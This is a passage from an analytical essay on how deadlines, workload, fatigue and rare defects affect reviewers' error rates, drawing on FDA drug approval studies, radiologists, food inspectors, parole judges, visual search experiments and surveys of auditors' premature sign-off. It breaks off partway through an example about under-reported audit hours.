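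The FDA published its own counts for groups of the same size, along with the names of the drugs. In its data, the difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.19 for withdrawals and 0.395 for boxed warnings). The table below compares these counts with Carpenter's corrected rates and the 2012 estimates. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference between the two groups. The ratios in the first four rows and all the intervals come from applying the usual formulas to the published counts, percentages and standard errors.

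| Data | Later problem | Approved just before the deadline | Other approvals | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter's 2008 correction | Either | 15% of 88 | 5% of 226 | 3.4 (1.5–7.9) |
| FDA | Withdrawal | 5 of 88 (5.7%) | 6 of 226 (2.7%) | 2.2 (0.7–7.4) |
| FDA | New boxed warning | 10 of 88 (11.4%) | 19 of 226 (8.4%) | 1.4 (0.6–3.1) |
| FDA | Either | 13 of 88 (14.8%) | 23 of 226 (10.2%) | 1.5 (0.7–3.2) |
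| Carpenter and colleagues, 2012 | Withdrawal | – | – | 6.9 (1.5–32) |
| Carpenter and colleagues, 2012 | New boxed warning | – | – | 3.3 (1.2–8.7) |

The fourth row comes from matching names across the FDA's two lists, because four drugs had both problems. It shows that Carpenter and the FDA agree almost exactly on the rate for the deadline drugs, 15%, but not on the comparison group, where Carpenter's 5% means about 11 drugs with problems and the FDA's lists contain 23.

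The results may depend heavily on which warnings count. Eight of those 23 are psychiatric drugs that received boxed warnings in 2005 or 2006. Among the deadline drugs, two diabetes drugs, Avandia and Actos, received theirs on the same day in August 2007. When the FDA warns about several similar drugs at once, the warning is poor evidence that it rushed its review of any one of them. The counts are also small enough for trivial choices to matter, such as counting the antibiotic Trovan twice among the deadline drugs because it came in two chemical forms.

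The comparison group has a more basic problem. The FDA counts a deadline approval only if it came in the first round of review, and 19 of the 23 other drugs with problems had needed two or three rounds. The FDA had already declined to approve those 19 at least once, so they are poor examples of how an ordinary drug fares in an unhurried review. The FDA also warns that its two-month windows don't necessarily match each application's goal date. That may be why only 28% of approvals in its table fall just before a deadline, while Throckmorton spoke of the vast majority. If many of the "other" drugs were also approved just before a deadline, the table understates any effect.

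The 2012 study compared 337 drugs more carefully. Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for the disease each drug treats, its novelty, its priority status, the year and the manufacturer's record. Deadline drugs also had about 1.7 times as many safety alerts. Manufacturers stopped selling particular dosage forms of them somewhat more often, though that could be due to chance. The team then matched deadline drugs with similar drugs approved at other times. Results varied with the matching method, but none showed statistically significantly fewer safety problems for deadline drugs. The estimate for withdrawals still has a wide interval, from 1.5 to 32, as expected when so few drugs are withdrawn.

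FDA staff members Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli objected again in *Time Enough for Safety*. They reported clear errors in the 2012 data and obvious confounding variables that the analysis omitted. With clean data and those variables added, they found that the relationship was neither robust nor statistically significant.

Two studies from 2017 also reached different results. *FDA Officials* (Mezher, 2017) describes an analysis by FDA officials of more than 200 drugs submitted since November 1997, of which 11 later left the market and 30 gained boxed warnings. Closeness to the goal date predicted neither outcome, while priority drugs were three and a half times as likely to gain a warning. But *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017) describes a *JAMA* study of 222 drugs approved from 2001 to 2010, in which approval near the deadline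 was associated with significantly more safety events. The *JAMA* study counted 123 events, partly because it included 59 FDA safety communications, which are milder than boxed warnings. Having more events makes a real difference easier to detect, but including milder ones makes the count a weaker measure of harm.

*Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017) concludes that later safety problems might not be avoidable with the data available at review. That conclusion goes too far, because the study tested facts that are easy to count, such as the size of the trials, and those can't show what a reviewer with more time might have noticed in the file.

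Nobody seriously disputes that approvals bunch up just before deadlines, and Throckmorton assumed it in his objection. The evidence for a safety difference is much weaker. Drugs approved just before their deadlines did worse in every set of counts, including the FDA's, but the odds ratio for the same 314 drugs ranges from 1.5 to 3.4, depending on whose counts are used. Even the FDA's figures are compatible with a tripling of the odds, so they don't show that deadlines are harmless. A modest association looks more likely than none, and the sevenfold figure for withdrawals is too fragile to use.

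### December, month-ends and holidays

Drug regulators also bunch decisions before dates that no law sets, such as the end of a month or year. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) covers 3,312 American drug approvals from 1980 to 2016 and 4,871 from Europe, Japan, China and South Korea up to 2014. December had 15.1% of approvals in the United States and 21.1% elsewhere, compared with about 8.3% if approvals were spread evenly across months. In the United States, the last ten or so days of a month had 45.5% more approvals than other ten-day periods, and elsewhere they had 50.5% more.

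Formal rules don't explain this pattern. Review clocks start when an application arrives, which can be at any time of year, and the FDA reports its output for a fiscal year that ends in September. Approvals also rose in the week before Thanksgiving in the United States but not in other countries, and in the week before Lunar New Year in Asia but not in America or Europe. Cohen and colleagues call this desk-clearing, meaning that people want to finish pending work before the next period starts.

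To measure safety, they counted reports of adverse effects and compared drugs for the same disease approved in the same year. American drugs approved in December had about 23% more reports than those approved in other months (95% interval 0 to 51%), and European ones had about 18% more (6 to 32%). Drugs approved at the end of a month had about 24% more reports in the United States (8 to 42%) but only 8% more in Europe (0 to 17%). Drugs approved just before Thanksgiving also had more reports in the United States, but not in Europe.

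These intervals are probably too narrow, because the researchers allowed for related errors within a disease but not within a drug. A drug that treats several diseases appears in the data once for each one, with the same number of reports every time. The number of reports also depends on how many people take a drug, although the American results held when the researchers controlled for market size.

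Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed approvals cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. To get the lower figure, they start with 77 December approvals a year, each with 20% more reports than the usual 1,200, and count 7.6% of the extra reports as deaths. But a report records a suspicion that a drug caused harm, and many harms go unreported, so the result is closer to an illustration than an estimate.

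### Haste, hard cases or a lower bar

Decisions made just before a deadline can have worse results even if nobody rushes, because reviewers may leave the hard cases until last. Suppose there are 80 clear files, of which 2% have a hidden defect, and 20 doubtful ones, of which 10% do. Reviewers decide 40 of the clear files early, and the other 40 and all 20 doubtful ones just before the deadline. The defect rate is then 2% in the early group and 4.7% in the deadline group, even if the reviewers examined every file with equal care.

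Several results count against this explanation. Carpenter and colleagues found much the same safety difference when they compared deadline drugs with drugs approved at a similar stage of review before the 1992 law, when no deadline was near. Cohen and colleagues found that drugs approved in December or at the end of a month were no more novel than others, either chemically or in their biological target, and that the December drugs had not been under review for unusually long. Still, these are crude measures of difficulty. A chemically ordinary drug can have a worrying trial result that its reviewers know about and later researchers don't, so hard cases may account for part of the difference.

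Manufacturers might also time weak applications to reach a busy reviewer in December. To test this, Cohen and colleagues used submission dates to work out when a decision on each American drug was due. Drugs due in December had no more adverse reports than others, and perhaps slightly fewer, which is evidence against strategic timing. The finding also weakens the case for haste. Many drugs due in December are presumably decided then, so if December reviews were careless in general, these drugs should have more adverse reports. The result fits haste only if reviewers mainly rush the files they pull into December from other months, or if the test was too imprecise to detect a small effect.

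FDA staff gave more direct evidence of haste in a 2003 survey by the inspector general of the agency's parent department, complaining that they had too little time to debate applications. The inspectors shared their concern that deadlines made reviewers rush to finish drug labels, which set out doses and warnings and are usually settled last. Carpenter and colleagues also found that the FDA consulted its outside expert committees less often on drugs under the deadlines than on earlier ones. Among drugs under the deadlines, it seemed to consult them least on those approved close to the date, but that result was statistically significant in only one of two models.

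The remaining possibility is that the criterion shifts, so reviewers see the same problems as before but approve anyway. A regulator has reasons to do this near the end of a year. It can cite approvals as evidence of productivity, but nobody sees the harm that a refusal prevented, and refusals anger manufacturers and patients. Drugs approved in December also had more adverse reports in years when that month had a larger share of all approvals, with about 10% more reports per drug in the United States when the share was nine percentage points higher. But a crowded December could mean less time for each file or more pressure to raise a disappointing annual total, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge they can't tell which.

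Data on refused drugs would help to distinguish the two explanations, because only a reviewer who sees less turns down more good drugs. Both research teams had data only on drugs that regulators eventually approved, so neither could make this comparison.

A lower bar could benefit patients if regulators are usually too cautious, since patients may gain more from quick access to useful drugs than they lose to the additional side effects. But as Cohen and colleagues observe, there is no good reason to be less strict only in the week before Thanksgiving. They suggest a holding period for drugs approved in the December rush, so that regulators could look at them again in early January before letting them go on sale. This would also provide evidence of whether the first reviewers had been hasty or had lowered the bar, because regulators would find problems nobody had noticed in the first case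 and doubts already written in the file in the second.

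## Workload, fatigue and rare defects

A reviewer who complains of too many cases may mean that she has less time for each one, that she is tired by the afternoon, or that she no longer expects a defect after reviewing hundreds of files without one. Each problem can raise the miss rate, but they need different remedies.

Suppose a reviewer reads 20 files a day at 20 minutes each, and one file in ten is defective. Cutting the 20 minutes to ten changes only the time per file. Adding ten files at 20 minutes each lengthens her day from under seven hours to ten without hurrying her, so any extra misses among the last ten files point to tiredness. If the number of files and the time per file stay the same but only one file in a hundred is defective, any change in the miss rate comes from the rarity of defects.

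A single management decision can change workload, fatigue and the share of defective files at once. If a company tells its staff to refer anything doubtful, the reviewer may get 40 files instead of 20, with the same two defective ones among them. She then has to read faster or work longer, and the share of defective files falls from 10% to 5%. A study that only compares busy days with quiet ones measures the combined effect of these changes.

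### Radiologists, pharmacists and the trouble with counting errors

The patent studies remain the best evidence on volume. Medicine ought to offer more evidence, because radiologists read many scans and colleagues often reread them. *Workload for radiologists during on-call hours* reports that on-call work rose fourfold between 2006 and 2020, with each scan weighted by the effort it takes.

The effect of such a rise on errors is harder to determine, because the error rate depends heavily on how researchers count. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* cites an average of 3–5% in daily practice and about 30% in retrospective studies. Much of that gap comes from the choice of scans. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* reports that radiologists erred on 33% of films that contained an abnormality, but on only about 4% of the ordinary mix of normal and abnormal films. If nearly all the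 errors are missed abnormalities, the 33% and 4% figures are consistent when about 12% of the films in that mix are abnormal.

The same dilution appears within a single set of scans. In *Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection*, readers missed 67 findings in 1,006 radiographs, or 6.7%. But only 41% of the radiographs were abnormal, so readers missed a finding in about 16% of the abnormal ones, assuming no more than one miss per radiograph.

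Comparing error rates on busy and quiet days can mislead if the share of abnormal scans also differs. For example, a radiologist might miss 30% of abnormalities however busy she is, and never raise a false alarm. If she reads 100 scans on a quiet day, ten of them abnormal, she makes three errors on average, a rate of 3%. If she reads 200 scans on a busy day, 12 of them abnormal, she makes 3.6 errors on average, a rate of 1.8%. Her error rate is 40% lower on the busy day, although she is no better at finding abnormalities.

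Averages over many shifts also hide any effect of workload. *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* covers 993 urgent scans from 21 overnight shifts. Consultants disagreed with the resident's report on 14.5% of the scans, and 5.6% of the reports had discrepancies serious enough to alter treatment. This is an average of about 47 scans and seven discrepancies a night, which doesn't show whether the discrepancy rate was higher on nights with 60 scans than on nights with 30.

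Pharmacists' work is closer to file review, since they check another person's written order before the patient gets the drug. *Health Information Technology Use and Patient Safety* describes a survey in which a third of Nebraska pharmacists reported being involved in at least one error in the previous six months. They blamed most of the problems on a workload that made them rush and skip proper checks. They may well be right, but they could report only the errors they knew about, and a heavy workload is easier to blame than their own carelessness.

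Yang, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Prescribing errors in electronic prescriptions for outpatients intercepted by pharmacists*, used errors recorded at a Chinese hospital instead of recollections. But they compared the error rate with the workload of the doctors who wrote the prescriptions, not that of the pharmacists who checked them. Counts of intercepted errors would also be a misleading measure of the pharmacists' performance, because if overworked pharmacists catch fewer errors, the recorded error rate falls and prescribing appears to have improved.

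### Food inspectors through the day

Tiredness is easier to study than volume of work because researchers can follow the same reviewer through the day. Ibanez and Toffel (2017) did this in *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment* with 86 food-safety inspectors in Alaska and in one county each of Illinois and New Jersey. They made 12,017 visits to 3,399 restaurants and other food businesses.

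The study compared how many violations the same inspector cited at the same business on different dates. Each inspection already completed that day lowered the count by 3.15%. An inspector on her fifth visit of the day would therefore cite about 12% fewer violations than if she had gone there first. Inspectors told the researchers that they sometimes overlook violations but don't invent them, so a lower count should mean more missed violations.

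Cleaner kitchens in the afternoon are unlikely to explain why inspectors found fewer violations later in their day. Ibanez and Toffel controlled for the time of day, and inspectors said that hygiene tends to get worse as more customers come through. Inspectors also don't seem to have left the easy places until last, since they visited businesses with a bad record very slightly later in the day than others. That order would tend to increase the number of violations found later.

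Inspectors also cited 5.07% fewer violations when a visit was likely to run past their usual finishing time. This is more a sign of a self-imposed deadline than of fatigue, and it resembles the way drug regulators clear pending work before holidays. It is also the less robust of the two results, since it loses statistical significance when the analysis controls for each hour of the day separately.

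The inspectors were not overworked. They made only one or two visits on 58% of their inspection days, and a visit lasted about an hour, according to Ibanez and Toffel's *Online Supplement to How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*. The average visit followed just under one other that day, so removing the decline over the day would raise citations by only about 3%. The published article, *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, gives a larger increase of 11% in violations, but that also requires doubling a separate effect, the influence of the previous visit.

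For each additional violation cited at one business, inspectors cited 1.51% more violations at the next, even if the visits were days apart. They also cited more after visiting a place that had deteriorated since its last inspection, while improvement made no difference in the working paper. Finding violations seems to make inspectors look harder for them, which suggests that a long run of clean kitchens may make them look less carefully.

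### Night shifts

Radiologists also seem to make more errors as a shift goes on. *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* describes research in which errors occurred nine hours into the shift on average and peaked between hours 10 and 12. If errors were spread evenly over a 12-hour shift, the average would be six hours.

Comparisons of day and night are less consistent. In the same review, the rate of major discrepancies for radiographs, ultrasound and ordinary CT scans was 0.13% by day and 0.14% overnight. For MRI and CT scans of blood vessels, the rate rose from 0.15% to 0.23%, or eight more per 10,000 scans. Both differences are statistically significant, but the first is too small to matter to a hospital.

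*Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* found no sign that junior radiologists did worse at night, based on 8,338 emergency reports by 14 of them. Senior colleagues corrected 25.1% of the daytime reports and 21.9% of the night-time ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and ten of the 14 did better at night. The study of 1,006 radiographs also found no significant difference between morning, evening and night shifts. Hospitals have fewer specialists on duty at night and receive a different mix of patients, so time of day is a poor measure of fatigue.

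### The parole judges

The best-known evidence about tired decision-makers comes from *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), which covers 1,112 rulings by eight judges on two Israeli parole boards over 50 days. A judge heard between 14 and 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each, and stopped for a morning snack and for lunch. The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end. After the break, the rate returned to 65%.

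Danziger and colleagues cautiously suggested that making repeated decisions wears judges down, so that they default to refusing prisoners' requests and leaving things as they are. Refusals took less work, averaging 5.2 minutes compared with 7.4 for approvals, and their written verdicts were about half as long.

The conclusion assumes that the order of cases was unrelated to their merits. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, interviewed lawyers, officials and a parole judge, examined another 227 decisions, and concluded that the order was not random. Prisoners without a lawyer usually went last in a session, and they won 15% of the time, compared with 35% for those with one. This difference could explain a fall of at most 20 percentage points, even if every early case had a lawyer and no late case did. Danziger's team replied that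 the decline remained after they controlled for lawyers, but *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (Glöckner, 2016) points out that they didn't say whether it was still as large.

Glöckner objected that scheduling could make the grant rate fall steeply towards lunchtime even if judges never tired or made mistakes. Judges have to finish a case before they can eat, and successful requests take longer. His simulation assumes that a judge can roughly guess how long the next case will take and won't start a long one just before lunch. With five minutes left, 12% of the requests that deserve to succeed would fit into the session, compared with 46% of those that don't. Since 36% of all requests succeed, only about 13% of the cases that fit would be successful.

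This explanation works only if judges know something about the upcoming cases, and Danziger and colleagues say the judges did not. Glöckner could still produce a decline of roughly 15% without assuming foresight, because the original analysis had dropped the last 5% of cases in each session and successive rulings tend to resemble each other. He also doubted that fatigue could have such a large effect. When 23 laboratories tested mental depletion on 2,142 people, they found an effect close to zero.

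Two members of the original team have since studied new parole board records. In *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025) analysed 804 rulings and found that the grant rate fell from about 60% to about 30% over a session. The decline remained when they controlled for the presence of a lawyer, and they included the late cases that the first study had dropped. They also tested several of Glöckner's predictions and found little sign that planning around breaks was the main cause. Officials told them that the prison service had set the order of cases at random, which contradicts what Weinshall-Margel and Shapard were told.

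A real, moderate decline now looks more likely than not, but the fall to zero is not reliable. The direction of the effect may also vary between settings. Meier and colleagues mention a study in which asylum judges were less likely to grant the earlier requests of the day.

Tired parole judges become stricter and tired food inspectors become more lenient, but both may be choosing the outcome that takes less work. A judge has to write more to release someone, and an inspector has to write more to cite a violation. In internal safety review, reviewers usually have to give reasons for a refusal but only sign an approval, so fatigue would push them towards approval unless the rules require as much writing to approve as to refuse.

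### When almost every file is sound

The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues were the first vision researchers to test how a target's rarity affects visual search. People in their experiments had to say whether an image contained a target among other items, much as an airport screener checks an X-ray of a bag for a weapon. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one and 30% when 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

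Searchers still miss fewer targets in total when targets are rare. In 1,000 bags, they would miss 35 of 500 targets in the first case and three of ten in the second. But the number of targets falls by a factor of 50, while the number missed falls by a factor of only about 12. An organisation that makes its product safer should therefore expect its reviewers to catch a smaller share of the defects that remain.

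Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on this experiment in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. When targets were rare, mostly at a prevalence of 2% to 5%, searchers demanded much more evidence before reporting one, and their criterion shifted by 1.8 standard deviations on average (95% interval 1.5 to 2.1). Their sensitivity hardly changed (0.13, interval −0.11 to 0.37).

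The true shift may be smaller, because small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, which often means that weak results went unpublished. Caruso and colleagues also could get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons.

Searchers also give up sooner when targets are rare. In experiments described in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, they looked at fewer objects per image and took less time to answer that there was no target. A reviewer who expects to find nothing may therefore spend less time on each file, even if nobody has asked her to.

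Some of the rise in misses when defects are rare is reasonable. A reviewer with a *d′* of 2 who wants to minimize total errors, counting all errors alike, should miss 16% of defects at 50% prevalence. At 1% prevalence, flagging items as readily would make almost every alarm false, so the same reviewer should miss 90%. People's miss rates in laboratory studies don't rise nearly that much. But a criterion that drifts with experience is not adjusted for how harmful a missed defect would be.

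#### Trained professionals and feedback

Training does not seem to protect against the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in radiologists and airport security officers, and Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices. This is serious for cancer screening, where *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts cancers at three or four per 1,000 women screened in North America. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* mentions miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, but neither figure isolates the effect of rarity, since tumours and well-hidden weapons are also hard to see.

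The shift in criterion was much larger when experimenters told people after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find, so people learn to expect nothing. In one study that Caruso and colleagues review, novices and experts looked for cancerous blood cells, and rarity changed both groups' criterion only when they received feedback. Another team found the same when people judged whether two photographs showed the same face.

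Most reviewers of safety files seldom learn whether they were right, so the laboratory figures may overstate the danger for them. These reviewers might even raise false alarms instead of missing defects. When people sort items into categories one at a time without feedback, and one category becomes rare, they start to include milder examples in it. A reviewer who hasn't seen a serious defect for months could likewise begin to treat trivial ones as serious, which would look from outside like a rise in standards.

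### Straight line, threshold or inverted U

Managers who set reviewers' workloads need to know how the miss rate changes as workload grows. If it rises in a straight line, taking one case away from a reviewer helps equally at any level. If it stays flat up to a threshold and then climbs, only reviewers above the threshold need a lighter load. If performance follows an inverted U, reviewers do best with a moderate load and get worse with too much or too little work.

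Hospital research suggests that the effect of workload is not linear. In their survey, Ibanez and Toffel cite studies in which staff sped up as they got busier but slowed down after long periods of overload. Busy staff also did fewer tasks, did them less completely and left gaps in the paperwork. But most of these studies concern people who deliver care, and a worse result for a hurried nurse's patient is different from a defect that a checker missed.

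The random-search model gives a rough idea of the effect of time pressure alone. If a reviewer has 40 hours in total and takes an average of 20 minutes to find each defect, the miss rate is almost zero for 15 files, 2% for 30, 14% for 60, 37% for 120 and 61% for 240. Each extra file raises the miss rate only slightly at first, most at around 60 files, and less after that because the reviewer is already missing so many defects. The curve would look like a threshold to a researcher who studied only reviewers with 15 to 60 files, and close to a straight line to one who studied those with 40 to 100.

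The field data cover too narrow a range of workloads to show whether performance declines steadily or collapses at some point. Ibanez and Toffel assume the same percentage drop for every additional inspection, and only 89 of the 12,017 visits were an inspector's sixth or later that day, so their data could not reveal a collapse at ten visits. Radiologists' errors peak after the tenth hour, which hints that the decline steepens late in long shifts.

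Support for an inverted U is weaker still. The experiments on rare targets changed the share of images with a target, not the number of images, so they don't show that bored reviewers perform badly. To show that reviewers can have too little work, a study would have to give them fewer cases with the same share of defects and find that they missed a larger share of them. Until then, a legal cap on daily cases, like those in some professions, rests partly on guesswork about the workload at which performance starts to fall.

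### Long written files

Very little of this evidence concerns people who read long documents. Caruso and colleagues' analysis covered searches of letters, shapes, objects, simulated baggage and medical images. Parole cases took six minutes each, and food inspectors examine kitchens rather than documents. Patent examiners do read long files, but the studies of them measured hours and workload, not fatigue over a day. Examiners are also not looking for rare defects, since their office refuses about a third of applications.

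The problem may well be worse in document review than in bag screening. A weapon in a bag is in one place, but a defect in a safety file may be a test result on page 12 that contradicts a claim on page 90. The reader has to remember the first when she reaches the second, so tiredness could reduce her sensitivity to defects as well as shift her criterion for reporting them. She can also stop searching carefully many times within one file, by skimming each appendix that looks routine.

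Other differences may make safety reviewers less likely than baggage screeners to miss rare defects. Someone who reads five files a week has far fewer chances to get used to finding nothing than a screener who sees hundreds of bags a day. A long file also usually contains some minor faults, and if reviewers respond as food inspectors do, finding those faults may keep them alert.

In the planted-error test on *British Medical Journal* reviewers, every paper contained nine major errors, so rarity can't explain why the reviewers missed most of them. The test didn't vary how common the errors were, so it doesn't show whether the same people would have missed even more with one serious error in every 50 papers.

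A proper experiment would plant a serious defect in half of one group's files and in one in 50 of the other's, allow the same time for each file, and randomize the reading order. The reading time required is probably one reason for the gap in the evidence. If a file takes four hours, a reviewer in the second group would encounter a planted defect about once every 200 hours, or five working weeks. Collecting 100 such encounters would take 20,000 hours, or about ten people reading full time for a year.

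## Signing off checks that were not done

Reviewers who are short of time may do a check less well, as patent examiners do when they have too few hours to read an application. When a check has many separate steps, they can also skip a step and record it as done. Most of the evidence on this comes from financial auditors, because researchers have questioned them about it since the 1970s. Auditors check other companies' accounts, not safety, but like internal safety reviewers, they follow a written list of steps, have a time budget, and sign for each step.

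Premature sign-off means recording a required check as done when neither it nor a substitute was done. For example, an auditor might have to match 30 invoices to delivery notes but run out of hours after 20. If she then signs for all 30, that is premature sign-off. If she rushes through all 30 and barely looks at the last ten, her check is shallow but her record is true. If one delivery note is missing and she believes the warehouse manager's story that it got wet, she has accepted a weak explanation, which is poor judgement about something she did check. She could also match the last ten at home and leave those hours off her time sheet, which auditors call under-reporting. Her time sheet would then be false, but the audit would be sound.

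Her honest options include asking for more hours, or writing that she matched 20 of the 30 invoices and letting her supervisor decide. Signing off on all 30 would not be premature sign-off if a colleague's test had already covered the last ten.

It is hard to distinguish a shallow check from a false one. A reviewer who opens a document for four seconds has looked at it, but she could hardly have noticed a fault. A reasonable test is whether she had any real chance of finding the defect that the step exists to catch. Intent complicates the distinction further, because auditors may also sign off steps or accept weak explanations through lack of competence, as Svanström (2016) points out in *Time Pressure, Training Activities and Dysfunctional Auditor Behaviour*.

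A supervisor can often spot a shallow check from its thin notes, but a tick for a skipped check looks the same as a tick for a completed one. If a check catches 70% of defects when done, but staff skip it in one file in ten and sign it off anyway, it catches 63% overall, while the records show that staff completed it every time.

### How many auditors admit it

Rhode's 1978 survey of 1,526 American accountants was the first large study of premature sign-off. It found that most had at some time signed for a required step without doing it or covering it another way, according to *Auditor Underreporting and Premature Sign-Off* (Bernardi and Arnold, 1996). Raghunathan (1991), in *Premature Signing-Off of Audit Procedures*, surveyed staff of the eight largest accounting firms, and 58% admitted doing so at some point in their careers. In a 1997 survey of 119 audit seniors, who run the daily work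 of an audit, 78% admitted doing so in the previous year.

Arnold, Bernardi and colleagues (2002) suggested in *Underreporting of Audit Time and Premature Sign-Off in Western Europe* that the rise from 58% to 78% might mean things were getting worse, but the two figures aren't comparable. The 1997 survey covered only seniors, and Raghunathan had found that senior staff were the most likely to sign off prematurely.

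They also don't show how often it happens, because an auditor who signs for 5,000 steps in her career, with only a one in 5,800 chance of faking each, still has a 58% chance of faking at least one. Raghunathan concluded that premature sign-off was not uncommon but did not seem frequent. The most common reasons people gave were that the step seemed inessential and that they lacked time.

McNair (1991) asked 150 junior auditors about ten ways of coping with a tight budget, and Arnold and colleagues sorted the answers by how severely firms punish each one. Firms generally overlook under-reporting, and 63% admitted it. Accepting a weak explanation from a client can lead to a reprimand, and 60% admitted that. Superficial review and premature sign-off can both lead to dismissal, and 35% admitted the first and 21% the second. The lower rates may mean that auditors avoid the worst acts or that they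 avoid admitting them, and a questionnaire can't show which.

The largest early study outside America, according to Pierce and Sweeney, was in Ireland. Otley and Pierce (1996), in *The Operation of Control-Systems in Large Audit Firms*, surveyed all the audit seniors in three of the six biggest firms by post and found evidence of premature sign-off and under-reporting. In *Auditor time budget pressure* (1996), they reported that this behaviour became sharply more frequent as auditors came to see their budgets as nearly unattainable. This is some evidence for a threshold, which the studies of food inspectors and radiologists could not provide. However, the auditors themselves judged how tight their budgets were, and someone who has cut corners has a motive to remember the budget as impossible.

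### The British survey

*The impact of time budget and time deadline pressures on audit behaviour* (Nehme, Michael and Haslam, 2022) draws on 145 usable questionnaires from auditors at the four largest firms in the UK. Respondents rated one set of statements about time budgets and another about deadlines, on a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree).

Respondents mostly rejected the idea that auditors claim to have performed controls they did not perform, with average scores of 3.89 for tight budgets and 3.97 for tight deadlines. But they were nearly neutral, at 3.17, on whether auditors under budget pressure prematurely sign off a required step without completing it or noting the omission. The two statements describe almost the same act. Respondents apparently found it easier to agree that colleagues "prematurely sign off" than that they make false claims, so admission rates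 from surveys with different wording should not be compared closely.

Respondents agreed much more strongly that auditors on tight budgets do chargeable work in their own time without reporting it (average 2.01), although they also agreed that auditors should not under-report (1.69). On deadlines, they tended to agree that superiors tell auditors to work faster (2.32) and that nobody consults auditors before setting the date (2.41). They also leaned towards agreeing that premature sign-off usually happens in low-risk parts of the audit (2.58), which limits the damage only if the firm has judged the risks correctly.

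Trainees disagreed more strongly than experienced staff with the statement about false claims under tight budgets (4.19 versus 3.72). Trainees do most of the detailed work, so they may know that false claims are rare, or they may be protecting themselves. Experienced staff review that work and may have caught some false claims.

Nehme and colleagues conclude that deadline pressure is associated with bad practice. Their data can't establish this, because they asked everyone how auditors in general behave under pressure and did not compare people under more pressure with people under less. The averages also don't show what percentage of auditors have signed off a check they did not do.

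### Budgets and deadlines in the same experiment

Margheim, Kelley and Pattison (2005), in *An Empirical Analysis Of The Effects Of Auditor Time Budget Pressure*, varied the time pressure across four versions of a case about the audit of a small software company. In some versions, the client had negotiated a lower fee and the manager had cut the budgeted hours by about 20%. In some, merger talks had brought the due date forward, which reduced the available days by about 20%. Each respondent read one version and estimated the chance that the auditors in it would do various things at least once during the audit. The table gives the average estimates for the junior auditor in the case.

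| What the junior auditor might do | Neither cut | Earlier deadline only | Smaller budget only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign off a step prematurely | 26% | 39% | 31% | 42% |
| Review documents superficially | 27% | 47% | 41% | 61% |
| Accept a weak client explanation | 39% | 60% | 55% | 60% |
| Under-report hours | 34% | 32% | 40% | 51% |

Only the deadline had a statistically significant effect on premature sign-off, and only the budget had one on under-reporting of hours. This is to be expected because an auditor can meet a budget by working evenings without recording them, but hiding her hours doesn't postpone a deadline. Once she has no free evenings left before the deadline, she can only miss it or do less work.

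The pattern was less clear for the senior auditor in the case, whom only the 61 senior respondents assessed. Their estimates of premature sign-off rose from 24% without either pressure to 44% with both, but neither had a significant effect alone. The smaller budget again raised expected under-reporting, from 37% to 60%.

These are guesses about fictional colleagues, and only 29% of those who received the case replied. People who had seen colleagues cut corners may have been more or less willing to answer than others. The comparison between versions is more trustworthy than the percentages, because the researchers sent out equal numbers of each version and the versions differed only in the hours and the date.

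Other studies differ on which shortcuts auditors take under budget pressure. Nehme and colleagues summarise two by Coram, Ng and Woodliff. The first, a 2003 survey of Australian auditors, found heavy budget pressure that occasionally led to poorer work. In the second, from 2004, budget pressure made auditors more willing to accept doubtful evidence, while they tended to test smaller samples when the risk of a misstatement was low. By contrast, *Time budget pressure, auditors' personality type* (Gundry and Liyanarachchi, 2007) found that budget pressure in New Zealand was related to premature sign-off but not to accepting weak explanations.

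In a 2006 study of a developing country, also summarised by Nehme and colleagues, Soobaroyen and Chengabroyan found that premature sign-off became more common as budgets tightened, then less common when they were very tight. Perhaps auditors feel free to overrun a budget openly once it is obviously unrealistic. But most of the earlier studies that Arnold and colleagues list had fewer than 200 respondents, so some of these contradictions may be due to chance.

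### How hidden hours shrink the next budget

Bernardi and Arnold asked 494 managers and seniors at five of the six largest American accounting firms to predict what an auditor would do if her time budget for checking a client's inventory was too small and her supervisor had refused her request for more. Respondents divided 100 points among four actions according to how likely they thought each was. On average, they gave 33 to finishing the work and reporting all the extra hours, 41 to finishing and reporting some of them, 19 to finishing and reporting none, and 7 to stopping when the budget ran out and signing off anyway.

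The 7% figure is much lower than the estimates of 24% to 44% by Margheim and colleagues, but it applies to one task rather than a whole audit. If four tasks each had an independent 7% chance of premature sign-off, the chance of at least one would be 25%. Respondents gave almost the same figure whether the whole audit was slightly or well over budget, so this study does not support the sharp rise that Otley and Pierce found.

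Bernardi and Arnold asked about another auditor because people answer more flatteringly about themselves. In an earlier study, auditors had rated themselves less likely than a typical assistant to under-report or sign off prematurely. But people may also exaggerate others' misconduct, so the 7 could be too high or too low.

Unpaid hours seem harmless at first, since the audit gets done. The harm comes through the next budget, as in this invented example:

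1. A task takes 100 hours, but the budget allows 90.
2. The auditor works 100 hours and records 90, because she doesn't want to look slow.
3. The manager who plans next year's audit sees from the records that 90 hours were enough.
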